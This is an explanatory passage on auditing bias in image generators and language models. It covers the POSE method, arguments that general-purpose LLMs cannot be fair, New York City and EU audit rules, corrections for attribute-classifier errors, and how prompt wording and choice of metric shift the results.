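Counting the men and women in generated images reveals little about bias when the prompt already specifies gender. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four open image generators for "a realistic photograph" of a man or a woman working in each of 20 occupations, using the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair. The generators drew the requested gender in at least 97% of images, but they more often showed the men doing the job and the women idle or posing for the camera.

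Earlier studies of this kind looked for cues chosen in advance, such as smiles, while POSE, the team's audit method, finds cues in the images themselves. A vision-language model describes each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze and objects, with instructions not to mention or guess gender. The team groups similar phrases into a list of visual features and fixes the list before comparing men with women, so it can't pick the features with the largest gaps. The model then marks each feature as present or absent in every image. Separate software estimates age and head position and checks whether the person is holding an object.

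One of the two main measures shows what the job adds to the difference:

role-specific gap = (women − men, with the job) − (women − men, without a job)

Here "women" and "men" are the percentages of images of each group that show a feature. Suppose 40% of female chefs and 80% of male chefs are shown cooking, compared with 5% of women and 10% of men in portraits whose prompt names no job. The gap is −40 points for chefs and −5 points for the plain portraits, so the role-specific gap is −40 − (−5) = −35 percentage points. In the actual results, gaps in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job.

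The other measure combines all the features into one stereotype score per image. To score a picture of a chef, the team finds the combination of features that separates women from men in the other 19 occupations, then measures how far the picture lies in the "woman" direction. A generator's result is the average score difference within pairs, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The version in the table covers only activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects, so long hair or a beard doesn't affect the score.

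| Generator | Difference between women and men |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 |
| Two images of the same gender, any generator | 0.00 |

Differences tended to be larger in occupations with few women, and this pattern was statistically significant for three of the four generators. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. However, the jobs with the largest gaps were only weakly consistent across generators, so results for one generator can't be assumed to hold for another.

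The team also tried to remove the bias. The layout of an image forms in the first 10 to 20% of the denoising steps, so their sampler follows the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions early on and the user's prompt afterwards. This cut the differences in the table by 79 to 97% and still produced the requested gender in at least 95% of images. The age gap fell by only 29 to 40%.

An older method, Fair Diffusion, reversed some of the stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 2.0. The reversed stereotypes cancelled out the others in the stereotype score, so the method appeared to do just as well, with a score of 0.02. But its role-specific gaps, added up without regard to direction, were 29% larger than before.

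### Can a general-purpose model be fair at all?

Some researchers think that better tests can't solve the underlying problem. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, start from the conflict between measures, which they note can't be avoided even approximately in real settings. They then make a stronger claim, that a general-purpose language model can't be fair even by a single demanding measure. They give several reasons:

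- A lender can delete the "gender" column from a table, but nobody can delete gender or nationality from a web crawl. In a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and found a trip to South America easy, removing her origin also removes the explanation.
- Group measures need a target population, and a language model doesn't have one. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no useful model can be fair across every population it might meet.
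- Different tasks need different things. A model should ignore gender when it judges a loan, but may need it to give medical advice, and no current method can remove an association for one task only.
- Fair parts don't add up to a fair system. Suppose a CV filter and a written test each pass half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both, half of the men get an interview. If women's results on the two are unrelated, only a quarter of the women do.

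They add that measures of fairness for websites are no longer useful when a chatbot answers from the websites' content without sending them any visitors. They also argue that good results on BBQ don't prove fairness, because measuring no associations in a few test cases is a much weaker property than fairness.

Bouchard accepts that no test can certify a model in general, and so tests one use at a time. A hospital that wants summaries of clinical notes can test a model on a sample of its own notes, whereas a general audit has no such population to sample. Vladimirova and colleagues put more of the blame on poor reporting. They propose a "Fairness Card" on which developers state the prompts, sampling settings, scoring tools and treatment of refusals behind each result. They say the card would be less urgent if large studies showed that verdicts stayed the same across prompts and scoring methods,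 and that refusals didn't disadvantage any group.

These replies don't refute the impossibility claim, but they make it less important. Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for specific contexts, and they acknowledge that their argument isn't mathematical and that nobody knows to what extent a model could satisfy the measures. Some of their reasons also apply to classifiers. For example, the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was unfair even though race wasn't one of its inputs, and a lending model that is fair in one city may not be fair in another. Chatbots differ in that their developers can't list what people will use them for, whereas a bank can say which city it lends in.

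### Required and voluntary tests

The legal duties depend mostly on what a system is used for and only partly on the kind of model it contains. The table compares New York City's rules on hiring tools with the European Union's AI Act.

| System | Required by these laws | Left to the developer or user |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that screens job applicants in New York City | Yearly audit of selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and by both together | Error rates, calibration, swapped names |
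| High-risk system in the EU, such as one for hiring or credit | Checking the data for likely biases and acting on them | Which fairness measure to use |
| General-purpose chatbot or image generator | In the EU, technical documentation that covers methods for detecting bias in the data | BBQ, group shares, paired prompts, POSE |

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or AI, so it can apply to a language model that scores CVs as well as to a classical model. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. But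 the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the score the same weight as other factors may therefore be exempt.

The required measure is the ratio of selection rates. New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* include an example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), for a ratio of 0.979. Native American women have the lowest ratio in the example, 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unstable figures but leaves the smallest groups unprotected.

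For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer must publish such a figure but doesn't have to stop using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't measure who was qualified. A perfect predictor could get a low ratio if the groups' base rates differed, and a tool that selected applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.

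Few employers have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found 14 audit reports among 267 employers. Most of those audits stayed within the US rule of thumb for selection ratios, but the researchers suspect that companies withhold audits with bad results because publishing evidence of discrimination could invite a lawsuit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

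Enforcement was weak in the first two years. According to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's own staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since promised to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

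Unlike New York, which requires a measurement, Illinois bans discriminatory results. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 the state's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's rights. The Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this, under strict conditions, since a developer who doesn't know anyone's group can't calculate any of the four measures. It doesn't prescribe a formula or a cut-off. The requirements for hiring and credit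 systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Companies decide for themselves which bias results to include in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, include results on BBQ. Vladimirova and colleagues contrast the GPT-5 report with Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which emphasises safety and review processes, and with DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, which has little or nothing on bias. OpenAI published the gender and race shares of people depicted by 4o image generation, but did not do so for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

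A New York employer's audit covers one decision about real applicants, while BBQ covers invented people. The employer can't replace the audit with a test that gives a better result, though it can fail to publish what the audit finds. A developer can drop BBQ from its next system card without breaking either law. Both tests may apply to the same language model. If an employer uses the model to rank applicants, the audit has to measure how often it selects each group, regardless of its BBQ score.

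## How far can bias measurements on generated output be trusted?

The test set for a classifier usually records which group each person belongs to, but generated people have no such record. Auditors therefore rely on attribute classifiers to infer their group, and any mistakes these classifiers make carry over into the result. The prompts, categories and metric an auditor chooses also affect the result.

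### Correcting the count

Suppose 20% of a generator's images show women, and the attribute classifier correctly labels 90% of the women and 95% of the men. In 1,000 images, it labels 180 of the 200 women correctly, but it also labels 40 of the 800 men as women. The auditor therefore counts 220 women, or 22%.

Let p be the true share of women, m the measured share, a the accuracy on women and b the accuracy on men. Then

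m = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.20, the true share.

With these error rates, the measured share of women is too high when the true share is below a third and too low when it is above. A true share of 60% would be measured as 56%. The errors also shrink every difference between two shares by 15%. If women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the output, the measured shares would be 26.25% and 13.5%, and the 15 points of amplification would be measured as 12.75.

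Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this correction on real generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. They had people label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs and about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion. Their method, CLEAM, takes a and b from the attribute classifier's results on real photographs with known labels, then corrects the average count over 30 batches of 400 generated images. The table shows the share of women for StyleGAN2, one of the GANs, with two attribute classifiers.

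| Attribute classifier | Accuracy on women / men | Measured | Corrected | Labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 64.2% |

For ResNet-18, the correction reduced the error from 3.2 percentage points to 0.4 (from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share). With the weaker VGG-16, the generator would have appeared almost balanced in an uncorrected audit.

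Teo and colleagues point out that some published methods for making generators fairer reported improvements of only 0.3% to 2.4%, less than the smallest error they found for StyleGAN2. The improvements may still be real, because if the attribute classifier has the same error rates on both generators, it shrinks the difference between them but doesn't reverse it. But it can still rank generators wrongly when they are near the target. With ResNet-18, a generator that drew exactly 50% women would be measured at 48.2%, while one that drew 52% would be measured at 50.1% and look fairer.

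### Do the error rates carry over to generated faces?

CLEAM needs classifier error rates that hold for the generated images. Teo and colleagues found that rates from real photographs were close enough for the generators they tested, but they aren't always. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that stated gender and race, and ran three common attribute classifiers on the cropped faces. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on gender for prompts that stated only gender and race.

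| Attribute classifier | Version 2.1: women / men | Version 3.5 Medium: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1% / 99.6% | 76.5% / 100% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% / 87.5% | 83.0% / 89.8% |
| FairFace | 96.8% / 98.9% | 99.8% / 100% |

FairFace's results suggest that the generators nearly always drew the requested gender, so most of the errors come from DeepFace rather than the generators. On version 2.1's images, DeepFace correctly identified the gender of only 32.5% of Black women and 11.3% of women whose prompt called them "unhappy". It may count a female engineer as a man simply because her expression is stern.

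This matters for the audit in which Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to compare versions of Stable Diffusion. They argue that only an implausibly large error, all in one direction, could explain the predominance of men in their images. Doh and colleagues found such an error. DeepFace labelled 22.7% of the people in version 2.1's images as women, and the correction with a = 0.511 and b = 0.996 raises this to 44%. The average gap with the workforce would then fall from 27.6 points to about six. The improvement in 3 Medium could also disappear, because DeepFace recognises women better in newer images. Corrected with the rates for 3.5 Medium, 3 Medium's share of women would be 39%, below the 44% for version 2.1.

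These corrected figures are probably too high. One author checked 50 of the images by eye and disagreed with DeepFace on only two, but error rates this high should have produced more disagreements. However, the sample covered all the models, so only about a dozen images would have come from version 2.1. An auditor could measure DeepFace's accuracy by hand-labelling a few hundred images of each gender from every generator. With 400 images of women, an accuracy estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

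Other recent tests also show that accuracy depends on the images:

- *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 generated faces from prompts that stated the group. DeepFace was right about gender for 92.7% of them, FairFace for 99.7% and CLIP for 99.9%.
- *BiasIG* (2026) used 1,000 generated images that ten people had labelled. CLIP was right about sex for only 87.2%, race for 71.4% and age for 37.9%. InternVL, a newer vision-language model, reached 100%, 98.6% and 95.2% after fine-tuning on about 195,000 labelled faces.

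### Perceived gender and race

A generated person has no gender identity, so nobody can check a gender label against one. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that such a person has only a perceived gender, which can be a valid basis for measuring how images portray women. Perceived gender can't capture bias against transgender and nonbinary people. With only two labels, an androgynous face has to count as a man's or a woman's, and a generator that never produces such faces scores no worse in the audit.

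Dong and Wang also recommend averaging the attribute classifier's scores instead of counting its final labels. If the classifier gives each of 100 faces a 70% probability of being a woman's, counting labels gives 100 women and averaging scores gives 70. Averaging is better if the probabilities are well calibrated, and it avoids the sharp cut-off that made "smiling" hard to measure in the tests on celebrity photographs.

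Race is harder to label than gender. Even people often disagreed about race when Girrbach and colleagues checked their labels for LAION-400M. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA correctly labelled gender for 96% of faces in a standard collection, but race for only 56% to 60%. It correctly labelled the race of at most 20% of the Southeast Asian faces.

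Accuracy was much higher on generated faces partly because the test was easier. LLaVA had seven categories to choose from, while the test with 1,832 faces used four and left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because attribute classifiers confuse them with other groups. A prompt that names a race may also produce faces that look especially typical of it. Doh and colleagues found that "Asian" produced only faces that looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese, which a count of Asian people would not show. Mucher and colleagues therefore measured skin tone and the similarity between images as well as race.

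### Changing the prompt

Even if every image were classified correctly, the measurement would cover only the prompts tested. When Teo and colleagues had Stable Diffusion's images labelled by hand, women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". These prompts mean nearly the same thing, but their results differ by up to 36 percentage points, far more than the attribute classifier's error of less than two points on the same images.

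Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a program that looks for neutral-sounding prompts with skewed results. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step, small classifiers use the image generator's internal activity to estimate how likely each draft is to produce, for example, a man. The program keeps the drafts with the highest

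log P(prompt) + λ × log P(man given prompt)

where the first term favours natural text and λ sets the weight of the second. The team made 100 prompts for each target, removed those that gave the gender away, and generated ten images from each of the rest.

| Model | Men: ordinary job prompts | Men: search for men | Women: ordinary job prompts | Women: search for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53% | 91% | 47% | 66% |
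| The same, fine-tuned to reduce bias | 49% | 76% | 51% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 61% | 95% | 39% | 83% |

The fine-tuned model seems to have no bias overall on ordinary job prompts, but the search found prompts for which it generated three men for every woman. Small additions to a prompt could have a large effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

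These are deliberately extreme cases, so they don't show what typical users get. Some prompts also hint at gender, such as one for an engineer in "a red dress", and one published example contains the word "her". On two newer models, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the simpler method of asking a language model for subtly biased prompts produced more men than the search did, although the team had to run a reduced version of the search there.

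*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested how the setting described in a prompt affects generated images of people in 92 occupations. Its 1,656 prompts gave no context, a place and activity that fit the occupation, or an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Four generators each made ten images per prompt, 66,240 in all, and GPT-5-mini recorded up to 30 features of each image. The setting made little difference to gender in strongly stereotyped occupations. Each generator showed dancers as women in at least 98% of images and mechanics as men in at least 94%, and these shares varied by no more than eight percentage points between settings.

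Their overall result depends on how they average. For each feature, they calculate

bias intensity = 1 − H / log k

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the k possible labels. The result is 0 for an even spread and 1 if every image has the same label. With all occupations pooled, unrelated settings raised the average from 0.452 to 0.499. Calculated for each occupation and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

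Pooled bias intensity can rise while the average per job falls. Suppose the output shows only men for one job and only women for another, so the pooled intensity is 0 and the average per job is 1. If an unrelated setting makes the second job half men, the pooled share of men rises to 75% and the pooled intensity to 0.19, while the average per job falls to 0.5. Kolli and colleagues similarly conclude that unrelated settings pull different jobs towards a shared default.

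They also report that 93% of the links between jobs and labels stayed the same when they varied the prompts. But the average label appeared in only about 1% of images, and changes in something so rare are hard to detect, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two studies don't really conflict, because a new setting can have little effect when 99% of the images for a job already show women, and the search could add moods and clothes.

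### Metrics and human judgement

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested whether standard metrics agree with human perception. The study used 21,140 images of people in 151 occupations, generated with DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5 from English and German prompts. Visitors to a website saw up to four images from each of two models and voted on bias, image quality and match with the prompt. The researchers converted the 1,377 votes from 459 comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

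The bias metric, average distance from equal shares, agreed fairly well with the votes. DALL-E 3 came first on both, and visitors gave the lowest ratings to FLUX and Playground, whose English images showed 87% and 91% white people. On English prompts alone, visitors rated Midjourney six to 11 Elo points above DALL-E 3, but that lead means winning only about 51% or 52% of comparisons, so it could be chance. Visitors' ratings of image quality disagreed much more with FID, a standard metric that compares generated images with real ones. DALL-E 3 had the best FID score and the worst quality rating from visitors.

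Human votes aren't a perfect standard for bias either. Visitors compared the images with society's expectations, while the metric compared them with equal shares. Four images are also too few to estimate proportions well. A generator that draws 80% men will still show both men and women in 59% of sets of four.

Automated ratings of bias agree with human ratings more closely for some types of bias than for others. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), ratings by vision-language models correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but at 0.51 to 0.60 for less visible categories.

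### Errors in audits of classifiers

Audits of classifiers often lack reliable group labels too. Dong and Wang note that US law originally restricted lenders from collecting data on race and sex. In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau looked for racial disparities in car loans by estimating borrowers' race from surnames and addresses.

Such estimates usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 200 loan applications, a tenth of the people in each estimated group really belonged to the other. If these errors were unrelated to the decisions, the measured approval rates would be 54.8% and 45.2% instead of 56% and 44%, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 9.6.

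The test data may also be more or less balanced than it appears. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) checked real photographs from CelebA and faces made by a GAN for equal representation. Allowing for the attribute classifier's errors affected 88 of 126 results, making 84 of them more lenient. Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, as with the hospital algorithm's medical costs and COMPAS's rearrests.

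### Which differences are larger than the errors?

The table applies these problems to comparisons between the two families from earlier experiments.

| Comparison | Difference | Larger than the likely error? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds: generative classifier and best alternative | 46.5 points | Yes. The researchers built the images, so the groups are known |
| The same on CelebA | 0.5 points | No. This is about one photograph |
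| Racial approval gap on COMPAS: GPT-4o-mini and classical models | 32.1 points | Probably. Race is on record, but another prompt might change the result |
| Amplification: the cooking classifier (17 points) and Stable Diffusion (0.7 to 12.6 points) | 4 to 16 points | Unclear. The data differs, and the choice of captions and prompts moves the second figure by 12 points |

Comparisons are most reliable when both models make decisions about the same examples and the groups are recorded. Comparisons that involve open-ended generation are weaker. For example, a large diffusion model added a shift of about one point to clear-cut attributes, which is smaller than many of the counting errors above. Some of the error should cancel, though, because the same attribute classifier judged the real and the generated images.

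Differences between generators can be much larger than the classifier's error. In Balestrio's audit, DeepFace labelled 94% of the people drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women, compared with 29% for GPT Image 1.5. Even if DeepFace had missed as many women in GPT Image's pictures as it did in Stable Diffusion 2.1's, women would make up about 57% of the people in GPT Image's pictures, still far below Gemini's 94%.
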